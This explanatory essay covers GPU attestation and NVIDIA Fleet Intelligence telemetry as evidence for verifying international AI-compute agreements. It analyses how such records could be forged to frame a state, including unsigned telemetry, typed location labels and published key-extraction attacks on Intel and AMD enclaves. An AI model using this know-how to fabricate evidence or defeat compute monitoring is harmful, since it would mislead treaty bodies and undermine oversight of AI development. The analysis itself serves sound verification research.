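# Forging hardware attestation and chip telemetry to frame a state

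## What does an AI chip sign, and what does other software report about it?

In hardware attestation, a device signs a report to prove its identity and state to a distant party. Most large AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA, the leading maker, builds attestation into its data-centre GPUs. It also offers software that runs on the computer housing the chips and reports their temperature, power draw, level of use and network address. Companies use both to protect data and keep machines working properly. Governments now want such records to check where chips have gone, and an international AI agreement could require them as proof that its members keep to its limits.

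Suppose several states have agreed to keep their AI training below some limit. One of them, the accuser, shows the others a file that records thousands of chips belonging to another member, the accused, running in a place where there should be none. Every signature in the file is valid and traces back to the manufacturer. The accused has not done this, and its officials can deny the charge, but the signature check that the other members rely on gives the same result for a true record and for one forged with a stolen key.

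How much weight that file deserves depends on which parts of it a chip signed. With today's tools, that is a small part.

### Signatures, hashes, nonces and certificates

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the signing key, secret and can give the other, the public key, to anyone. The owner computes the signature from the signing key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If the scheme is sound, working out the signing key from the public key would take more computing power than anybody has.

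Messages vary in length, so the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, so the hash identifies the file without containing it. A verifier that has the hash of approved firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) can tell whether a chip loaded that firmware.

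In symbols, with *k* for the signing key, *K* for the public key, *m* for the message and *H* for the hash function:

- signing: *s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*m*))
- checking: Verify(*K*, *H*(*m*), *s*) = accept or reject

The check has three inputs, which don't include when *s* was computed or which machine computed it. If a copy of *k* exists outside the chip, anyone who has it can produce an *s* that passes, and the check can't distinguish that *s* from one the chip produced.

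A signed report passes the check for as long as verifiers trust the key, so someone could present an old report as new. To prevent this, a verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed answer. An answer that contains the nonce cannot be older than the nonce. But this protects only the party that chose the number. A third state that reads the file months later cannot tell from the number when it was generated, and has to trust someone's account.

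The verifier also needs to know whose public key *K* is. It learns this from a certificate, a short signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The verifier checks the certificate's signature with the issuer's public key, which has its own certificate, and so on up a certificate chain to a root certificate that the manufacturer signs for itself. The verifier has to get the root from a source it already trusts, because no higher certificate supports it. If a key leaks, the issuer can revoke the key's certificate by giving public notice that nobody should rely on it any longer.

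*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an essay from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes how attestation works. A device has its own key pair and a vendor-issued certificate for it. The device signs claims about itself and sends them with the certificate to a verifier, which compares the claims with a policy and decides whether the device passes.

### One attestation, step by step

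NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works inside its chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the details from outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Using a server with eight H100 GPUs, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, they intercepted the functions that NVIDIA's own software uses to fetch certificates and reports. The server ran in confidential computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the company that owns the server. In this mode, the customer's program checks that the GPU is genuine before sending it anything.

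During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret number, the device identity key, into fuses on each chip. Every key is different, and nobody can change it afterwards. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key, and that certificate marks the chip as an authentic NVIDIA product.

The chip signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it generates when it starts. Boot code that nobody can alter runs first, and the chip loads and authenticates its initial firmware. It then derives the attestation key pair from the fused secret and hashes of particular pieces of firmware, so different firmware yields a different key. The chip uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. The device identity key would be more valuable to a forger than the attestation key, because anyone with a copy could certify attestation keys they had made themselves.

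A verifier first collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU, supplies the provisioner certificate, the model certificate and the root certificate. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a tampered driver might supply a false one. It then verifies the signatures up to the root and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

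The verifier requests the attestation report only after that. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool lists a nonce among the inputs. Intel, which runs its own verification service, describes client software that generates a 32-byte nonce. That allows 2²⁵⁶ values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so two requests will not share a nonce by accident.

The returned report has 64 measurement records. Each holds a measurement specification, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A metadata block beside them identifies the driver and firmware versions. The chip signs the report with its attestation key, and the verifier checks the signature with the attestation certificate.

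The verifier needs reference values to interpret the 64 hashes. NVIDIA publishes files of these values for each version of the driver and of the graphics board's firmware, and signs the files under a separate certificate chain. The verifier downloads the files for the versions listed in the metadata block, checks their signatures, and compares the hashes with the permitted values. If any hash doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the customer can start using the GPU.

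A customer can run these checks on its own machine, which is the tool's default, or have the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) run them. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, NRAS receives the report from the client, fetches the reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service describes these results as attestation tokens for other applications to rely on.

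The choice between a local and a remote check matters once there is a dispute. After a local check, the verifier has a report signed by the chip that it can show to others, but after a remote check it may have kept only the token. NVIDIA signs the token, so the token is only as reliable as NVIDIA's control over its own service. Using another company's service does not necessarily remove this dependence. When Intel's service checks a processor and an NVIDIA GPU together, it passes the GPU's report to NRAS, and it issues no token at all if NRAS is unavailable.

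### What a pass proves

A passed attestation check shows that someone with an attestation key signed the firmware hashes after the nonce was created, that NVIDIA's certificates lead to that key, and that the hashes match firmware NVIDIA has approved. If the key has never left its chip, then the signer was a genuine NVIDIA chip with known firmware. The verifier assumes that the key has never left the chip, and no step of the procedure tests this.

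Even if that condition holds, the 64 records describe only firmware and configuration. They do not include the chip's country, building or owner, or what it has been used to compute. A chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run can return the same hashes as one that has sat idle, provided that both run the same firmware in the same configuration. The Trusted Computing Group explains that a cloud operator can answer questions such as whether a device is in the expected data centre, because the operator controls suppliers and deployment. Customers can see little of that process, and a foreign government can presumably see less.

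The procedure also assumes a particular attacker, who in Gu and colleagues' threat model controls the host computer. This attacker can replace the operating system, tamper with traffic between processor and GPU, load other firmware or remove the GPU from its slot. The model excludes opening the chip package to probe its wiring, and it does not list the manufacturer as an adversary. This threat model suits a bank that rents GPUs and distrusts the company that owns them. An accused state has nearly the opposite problem. It owns and trusts the host, but has to fear that somebody else will sign in its chips' name, whether a thief with a copied key or a party with influence over NVIDIA.

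An accused state would also have trouble disputing how the attestation works, because most of the code is closed. From public material, Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two small processors inside the GPU carries out the attestation, since a talk by NVIDIA staff names one and the company's patents name the other. They regard the difference as harmless because both processors lie inside the part of the chip that users must trust anyway. That is fair as a point about security engineering, but the difference would matter more in a hearing, where the state's experts would be disputing a device that only its manufacturer can fully describe.

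### What Fleet Intelligence adds

An attestation report alone could not prove that anyone ran chips in the wrong place. The accuser would also need records of location and use, which come from a different kind of system. NVIDIA presented its version, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring data centres, and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

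The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the host computer to collect telemetry. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it gathers data and changes nothing. The agent streams the telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

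NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each field the agent collects. Once per machine, and again after any change, the agent records the hostname, the private and public IP addresses, the time of the last boot, and each GPU's model, serial number and unique identifier. It then continuously records measurements, including power in watts, total energy in millijoules, temperatures, clock speeds, and the share of time that parts of the chip are busy. Some of these measurements would interest anyone looking for a large training run. A separate counter tracks the activity of the tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic of deep learning, and other counters track the traffic between GPUs working on the same job.

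NVIDIA describes a chip signature for the integrity measurements but not for any of this telemetry. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent uploads telemetry with a separate login credential. It gets this credential in exchange for an access token when an operator enrols the machine, and stores it on the host. The credential shows that an upload came from an enrolled installation, or from someone who had the credential, but it does not tie a wattage or an IP address to a particular chip. Anyone who controls the host can therefore decide what the telemetry contains without any secret from inside the chip.

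Every day or on demand, the agent gets a signed attestation report from each supported GPU and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The nonce comes from an address that NVIDIA's servers provide at enrolment. The dashboard shows the result next to the telemetry, so a hasty reader might think the green mark applies to everything on the page.

| Item in the record | Where it comes from | Signature or credential |
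|---|---|---|
| Hashes of firmware and configuration | The GPU | The chip's attestation key (Blackwell and newer) |
| Result of the integrity check | NRAS | NVIDIA's signature on the result |
| GPU serial number and identifier, as telemetry | The agent | Login credential on the host |
| Power, temperature, utilisation | The agent | Login credential on the host |
| Hostname and IP addresses | The agent | Login credential on the host |
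| Compute zone and node group | The operator, through the agent | Login credential on the host |
| Signed inventory report | NVIDIA's cloud service | NVIDIA's signature on the file |

A chip's identity appears in the record twice, once in the cryptographically protected device identity certificate and once as a serial number that software read and passed on. A serial number and a "pass" in the same file do not show that the two belong to the same chip. To show that, somebody has to produce the certificate and match it to the serial number.

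Whether a Fleet Intelligence record includes a chip's signature also depends on the chip's generation. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits the agent's attestation to GPUs of the Blackwell generation and newer, on machines outside confidential-computing mode. The agent itself runs on older chips. Its README (NVIDIA, 2026) lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported, and the agent's installation check also accepts the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace. The H100, a Hopper chip, can attest in confidential-computing mode through other software, as the experiments by Gu and colleagues demonstrate, but Fleet Intelligence does not use this ability. A Fleet Intelligence record for a fleet of H100s is therefore entirely telemetry, and an accuser who wanted to fake one would not need to forge a chip signature.

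The signed inventory report deserves the most suspicion because it looks the most official. Customers can download their inventory as a plain table or as a version with NVIDIA's cryptographic signature, which NVIDIA recommends for regulatory compliance and audits. The signature lets a third party confirm that the service generated the file and that nobody has altered it since. But the table's contents reached NVIDIA from agents on other people's computers, and if those agents sent mistaken or deliberately false data, the signed report will contain it too.

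### Where the location comes from

Export inspectors care most about location, which is also the hardest field to trace to a source. The *Data Collection Rationale* lists no country, street address or coordinates among the machine metadata. The closest entry is the public IP address, which NVIDIA says it collects for auditing and for tracing outside access. An IP address suggests a country, but it identifies a point of connection to the internet, which may be some distance from the machine.

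The compute zone is a label for a group of machines at one physical or cloud site. The operator can enter it as text when enrolling the agent, so a compute zone called "Johor-2" is evidence only that someone typed that name. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide, the dashboard shows the label the agent passed on, or "Unassigned" if there was none, and as of version 1.4.2 customers can no longer set the label in the web interface.

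EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) attributes the location check to server telemetry combined with communications latency, the time messages take to travel. PC Guide's earlier *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relayed a Reuters report that the feature can indicate which country chips are operating in. Timing can be good evidence because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far the chip can be from a landmark server, one at a known location. The timing's value in a dispute would depend on whether the chip signs the reply that the server times. Neither the list of collected data nor the *Usage* guide describes such a measurement, so for now it is safer to treat a location in Fleet Intelligence as inferred by software and to ask for the data behind it.

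This is all acceptable in a monitoring product, because the telemetry was at first read by the operators themselves, who had no motive to falsify their own temperature readings. Once the readings go to an auditor, the operator may have reason to hide chips, and an enemy of the operator may have reason to report chips that don't exist.

### Why these records now carry consequences

The readings now go to auditors. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the tool covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and rising, still fewer than the hundreds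 of thousands it says are in its own cloud. The company will also keep checking customers' sites in person after shipment.

The timing was partly political. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, noted that Nvidia's announcement came a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Pressure on cloud companies had begun earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The tool is free for customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expected the new measures to matter most for partners with business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

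BIS has few people to track chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an agency with extremely constrained resources, trying to follow chips through shell companies in several countries. BIS therefore has good reason to rely on records it can get without sending an inspector. The rules apply to companies, not governments, and no treaty is involved. Still, a record that counts against a cloud company in Malaysia would also be obvious evidence in a case against a state, and officials would by then be used to believing such records.

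Congress may make the practice a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The original version gave them 180 days. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows up to a year after enactment. That version requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

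The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the Commerce Department. Software, firmware, hardware and physical measures all qualify, including periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, location signals that the chip sends in reply to a ping, and company "attestations". These attestations are a firm's statements about its own chips, not cryptographic attestations. An exporter could therefore comply fully while producing records that no chip has signed, and how hard those records are to forge would depend on which mechanism the department chooses.

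In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, objected to the tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this.

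In early December 2026 the Act was still a bill, one of three chip-security measures that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for chip bills that committee members want in that package, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Rehman expected the final text before the end of the month. If the Act passes with the committee's deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to require a mechanism for every covered chip that is exported.

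## What must a forged record show to incriminate a state?

To prove that a state broke an AI agreement, an accuser has to show that a chip exists, that it was at a certain place, that the state controlled it, that it ran a certain workload at a certain time, and that the agreement prohibited that workload. A forger has to fake evidence for each of these claims that isn't already true.

A forged record could show less if the agreement limited only how much computing power each party may own. Inspectors would then need to look only for undeclared clusters of chips, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The accuser wouldn't have to prove what the chips compute, so a forger wouldn't have to invent it.

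### Who could sign each claim

| Claim | Who can sign it today | Who can only assert it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip exists | The chip, backed by the manufacturer's certificates | Anyone who quotes a serial number |
| It was at this place | No chip, in the tools NVIDIA documents | The operator, a network company, a witness |
| The accused controlled it | No chip; under an agreement, the accused could sign a register of its own chips | Sellers, banks, company registries, intelligence services |
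| It ran this workload at this time | No chip, outside limited prototypes | Monitoring software, the operator, staff |
| The agreement prohibited the workload | Nobody, because this is a judgement | The parties and their inspectors |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how chips might one day show their location by signing replies to landmark servers. They think this would probably require better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could fake its location.

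Control is harder to show, because no measurement of a chip can establish who directs its use. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of NVIDIA's California-based customers have Chinese owners. Somebody had to investigate the companies' ownership to learn this, since even a perfectly accurate location check would not have revealed it.

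Even when a company's guilt is clear, the accuser has to connect the company to its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring host governments to report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report could indicate complicity. This is sensible when the violation is real, but if the accuser has invented it, the government has nothing to report and its failure to report would still count against it.

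The workload claim also has to reach a certain size. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. The total computation is roughly

*C* = *N* × *R* × *u* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* the peak number of operations each can do per second, *u* the fraction of that peak they achieve, and *T* the time in seconds. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At 40% of that peak, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about five months, but 32 of them would need about 125 years. Evidence about 32 chips can therefore support a charge of smuggling,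 but an accuser who alleges a huge training run needs evidence about thousands, or a good reason to infer the rest from a few.

Whether the workload was prohibited is a legal question, and a forger can make it easier to answer by choosing which violation to allege. Under the framework Baker and colleagues propose, a state can break the rules by declaring a workload that turns out not to comply, or by running a large workload that it never declared. To fake a non-compliant declared workload, the accuser would have to invent code, data and a model that could survive expert examination. Faking an undeclared workload requires only a record of a large amount of computation that is missing from the accused's declarations, and the accuser can claim not to know what the computation was for.

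### What recent accusations rested on

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed restricted Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. The evidence came from loan documents that companies had submitted to Chinese regulators (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of NVIDIA's most powerful products, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the documents included the rack's serial number. The reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it, and nobody has explained how it reached China.

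That is decent evidence, and none of it comes from a chip. The warranty database shows that the rack exists. The evidence for its location and owner is the borrower's own filing, which is persuasive because companies seldom volunteer evidence against themselves, though some borrowers have invented collateral. The serial number adds less than it seems to, because anyone who has seen the rack or its paperwork could copy the number into another document.

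Another accusation that month also relied on documents. Bloomberg reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

The case that came closest to evidence from the chips themselves dates from October. The Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, as Liu reported in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026) says the data came from DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes GPU telemetry, and could be read without a password. Lava could not pinpoint the chips' physical location, according to Tom's Hardware's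 *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Lava's finding therefore consists of telemetry tied to a network rather than a location. There is no sign that anyone faked it. But as with Fleet Intelligence, whoever controlled the host computer could have made up the readings without owning a B300.

These accusations made headlines even though none of them rested on a report signed by a chip. Forging signatures would probably still be worth the trouble if the case went before a treaty body, where the accused would contest every document and the other members would want evidence they could check themselves. Loan papers, unlike a chip's report, are handled by people an investigator can question, such as a banker or a sales manager.

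### Usage records that researchers propose

The weakest part of any such case today is the evidence of what workload the chips ran. Researchers have proposed strengthening it with workload certificates. A chip would sign a statement of how it produced a result, for example that a given AI model came from particular code and data.

Baker and colleagues outline how a chip could produce a signed record of its workload. The chip would start only with approved system software, a safeguard called secure boot. Whoever loaded a workload would have to declare whether it was training or inference (running a finished model), and where in memory the data and the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) would be. The system software would compare this declaration with the code and with the data moving through the chip, and would then sign a certificate, or sign a log for inspectors to check later.

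An owner might delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would also store a count of issued certificates where the owner could not edit it. Inspectors could request the count at any time, sending a nonce with each request. In a stricter version, the chip would lose some functions unless someone confirmed receipt of its certificates.

Certificates could also feed into compute accounting, which works like an audit of a company's stock. Inspectors calculate how many chip-hours a data centre had available, subtract the ones its owner can account for, and see whether enough remain for a violation:

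*U* = *N* × *h* − *D*

The unexplained chip-hours are *U* = *Nh* − *D*, where *N* is the number of chips, *h* is the hours in the period, and *D* is the chip-hours of declared work that inspectors have confirmed. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7 million, the remaining 200,000 equal 20 hours of work for the whole data centre, which is too little for a large training run.

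To confirm *D*, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, as Scher and Thiergart describe. Baker and colleagues propose adding sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. Hidden work might make declared jobs run suspiciously slowly, or push electricity use above what those jobs needed. Any estimate of hidden work would be rough, because a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the hardware and the job.

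Compute accounting would constrain a forger too. Suppose the forger produces a fake certificate for 2 million chip-hours of secret training on those same 10,000 chips. Adding the 7 million confirmed hours brings the total to 9 million, more than the chips could have run. The forger would have to discredit the confirmed declarations, shrink the fake job to fit the chips' idle hours, or attribute it to unregistered chips.

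These systems are a long way from use. A limited version of workload certificates exists as open-source software, according to Baker and colleagues, but nobody has solved how to recognise a workload that its owner has disguised. They expected methods that rely on chips or attached devices to remain open to evasion until research made substantial progress. As of early 2025, most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. If today's chips prove too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart also thought the vast majority of approaches needed years of research, though they estimated that one design, a secure processor added to existing chips, could be ready in under two years.

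Proposals for AI agreements nevertheless rely on such records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on how owners use their computing power, and four include cryptographic proof of training.

No one yet accepts workload certificates, so a forger cannot counterfeit one. The certificates have no agreed format or recognised root certificate, and diplomats have never seen a genuine one to compare with a fake. For now, a forger has to support the workload claim with unsigned telemetry or testimony. If workload certificates come into use, a stolen signing key will become much more valuable, because a forger could then use it to fake evidence of what a chip computed as well as which firmware it loaded.

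### When the accuser is the cheat

Verification research is mostly about how a state might hide its own violations, not how someone might frame it. Baker and colleagues call the inspected party the Prover and the inspecting party the Verifier. The Prover holds the chips and may lie about them. Scher and Thiergart expect attempts to subvert verification to come from well-resourced states. O'Gara and colleagues want to protect their mechanisms against skilled attackers who would evade them to do forbidden work.

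In a framing, the accuser is the one cheating and usually doesn't hold the chips, which changes how useful each safeguard is. Tamper-proofing, for instance, stops an owner from extracting the key from its own chip, but an innocent owner wouldn't try to do that. It has more reason to fear that somebody copied the key before the chip was delivered, which no casing around the finished chip can prevent.

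The main papers consider dishonest inspectors but concentrate on abuses other than planting evidence. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and they recommend simple, open designs that both sides inspect, with physical limits on what the devices can transmit. Their summary lists compromised secrets, hindered innovation and centralised power as harms, but not planted evidence. They also assess each method's rate of false alarms, but the rate of accidental alarms doesn't indicate how often somebody will stage an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues worry about governments using the mechanisms for surveillance and about leaks of trade secrets.

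Some of these precautions would protect an innocent state anyway. An accuser would find it harder to rig a device that both sides had vetted. Baker and colleagues also discuss how to handle an untrustworthy chip designer, including how to keep it from abusing its authority to sign firmware.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a theoretical paper on proving that someone has trained a model, describes another kind of dishonest verifier. If the checks are good enough that no rational prover would cheat, a verifier who bears the cost of checking does best to report "Success" without looking. The paper proves that when honest checking has a cost and verifiers can report only "Success" or "Fail", no arrangement can make honesty the stable choice for both sides, at least while each sticks to one fixed strategy.

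This lazy verifier lets the guilty go free rather than framing the innocent, but the states that have to judge an accusation face a similar temptation. If accusers almost never forge evidence, nobody will want to pay for a laboratory to examine it, and the judges will be out of practice when the first good forgery arrives.

A forger may also succeed without proving anything. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive inspections, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters and partial penalties. Each step is reasonable if the suspicion is honest. But an accuser that wants to see inside a rival's data centres, or to halt its research for a month, might need only a forged record that is hard to dismiss. The accused could refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might presume that a refusal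 indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A state with legitimate secrets would then have to choose between exposing them and looking guilty.

### One dossier, two versions

In an invented case, an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations without approval and requires members to register their AI chips. One member accuses another of secretly training a model on 5,000 H100s for ten months. At 40% of peak speed, that would be just enough to cross the limit.

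In one version of the dossier, the attestation reports carry the signatures of chips on the accused's own register. This makes the link to the state very strong, because the state itself listed those chips. But the accuser needs the chips' signing keys, or a way to get certificates for its own keys, and it needs enough of them to make 5,000 chips believable. The accused has the real chips and can let inspectors count them. It may also have records of where they were and what they were running during those ten months. The signatures don't cover location or workload, so the accuser has to support those claims with telemetry that the accused's records might contradict.

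In the other version, the accuser buys a chip that is on nobody's register, runs it in its own laboratory, and says that an informer smuggled the chip's reports out of a hidden site in the accused's mountains. The accuser needs no stolen key, no help from the manufacturer and no access to the accused's hardware, because the chip and its signature are genuine. Baker and colleagues use a price of about $30,000 for an H100, so buying all 5,000 would cost about $150 million. Some governments could afford that, but a forger who wanted to spend less would present a few chips as a sample and let the informer describe the rest.

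The story is plausible because so many chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An invented site with 5,000 chips would fall below that size, so satellite images showing no data centre would not clear the accused state.

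The weakness of this version is that no signature connects the chip to the mountain or to the government. The accuser has to add purchase papers, network addresses, photographs or testimony, and investigators can test each of these. Sales records might lead to a buyer in the accuser's own country. But the accused state cannot produce a chip it has never had, or prove that its territory contains no hidden site. If it invites inspectors to the mountain and they find nothing, the accuser can reply that the chips have been moved.

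The other members should give the signature almost no weight in this version, because it proves only that a genuine chip exists somewhere, which nobody disputes. The case against the accused depends entirely on the informer and the papers.

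## Can an accuser obtain a chip's signing key?

The most damaging dossier would carry the signatures of chips that the accused state has registered. To forge those signatures, the accuser needs the chips' signing keys. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, in some cases with less than $1,000 of equipment. Their results show how much it costs to extract a key and what its holder can sign, but whether a stolen key would incriminate a particular state depends on how the accuser gained access to the chip.

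### Keys taken from server processors

The results concern trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected parts of a processor that hide a program's data from whoever runs the computer. Intel has two, SGX and the newer TDX, and AMD has SEV-SNP. A processor with a TEE signs attestation reports much as an NVIDIA GPU does, and in both cases verifiers assume the signing key has never leaked.

In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that extracts the key used to sign SGX reports. It requires physical access to a server and second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that a hacker with the key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

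A month later the researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from newer Intel servers, including those with TDX, with the same access and at the same cost. They forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard check accepted it at the highest level of trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for WireTap. But TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

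Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They had full administrative control of the host computer and its firmware. With the secret, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

The root secret matters so much because of how AMD derives its keys. Simplified to a single piece of firmware with version numbers from 0 to 255, the scheme is a chain of hashes:

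- *s*₂₅₅ = the root secret
- *s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)

The signing key for firmware version *i* is derived from the secret *s*ᵢ. A thief who steals *s*₄₀ can use the hash function *H* to compute the secrets for version 39 and below, but cannot reverse *H* to compute the secret for version 41. AMD can respond to the theft by releasing version 41. But a thief who has *s*₂₅₅ can compute every secret, including those for firmware that AMD has not yet written.

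### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The Ritual developer's essay adds that no update can repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the hardware does.

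AMD responded differently to the software attack. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's internal expert then saw no need to act on the second stage because it depended on the first. That is reasonable if everyone runs current firmware, but Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can reinstall older firmware. The root secret taken that way also produces signatures for the current version, so a verifier who sees an up-to-date version number in a report can't conclude that the chip's secret is safe.

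Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a customer has to trust AMD, and has to trust the company that houses the machine not to attack it physically. An accused state houses its own machines, so the danger comes from whoever had the chips earlier, such as the firm that assembled the servers or the carrier that delivered them. The manufacturers' promises don't cover what those people might have done.

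### Do the results carry over to GPUs?

All the extracted keys belong to processors. TEE.fail could use processor keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* reported, but it did not extract a GPU's own identity key, and neither did WireTap or Shen and Qin. Since an accusation about AI training would mostly concern GPUs, this is a large gap in the case that a forger could forge the evidence for one today.

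The price of $1,000 probably doesn't apply to data-centre GPUs. A server processor uses separate memory modules, while a GPU such as the H100 has its main memory sealed inside its own package. Someone stealing the key might have to open that package, which takes a laboratory and may destroy the chip. A government could pay for the laboratory, but if the GPU were ruined, it would struggle to return it without the owner noticing.

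The AMD result is a more worrying precedent. AMD, like NVIDIA, stores a secret in fuses during manufacture and relies on unchangeable boot code to guard it. Software extracted the secret anyway, and AMD cannot rewrite the boot code in processors it has already sold. The result does not show that NVIDIA's design has a similar flaw, but NVIDIA's code is mostly closed, so outsiders cannot rule one out. A government that found such a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret. A body that judges such evidence should treat the theft of a GPU key as possible but undemonstrated.

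### Whose chip would the forged report identify?

If an accuser can get close enough to a GPU to extract its key, the chip's certificate will link the forged report to that GPU, but not to its owner. The Ritual developer gives an example from cloud computing: anyone can take the firmware that Google publishes for its protected virtual machines, run it in a basement, and get a TDX report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

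The accuser therefore has to choose its victim's chips, or use others and explain how they came to be the victim's.

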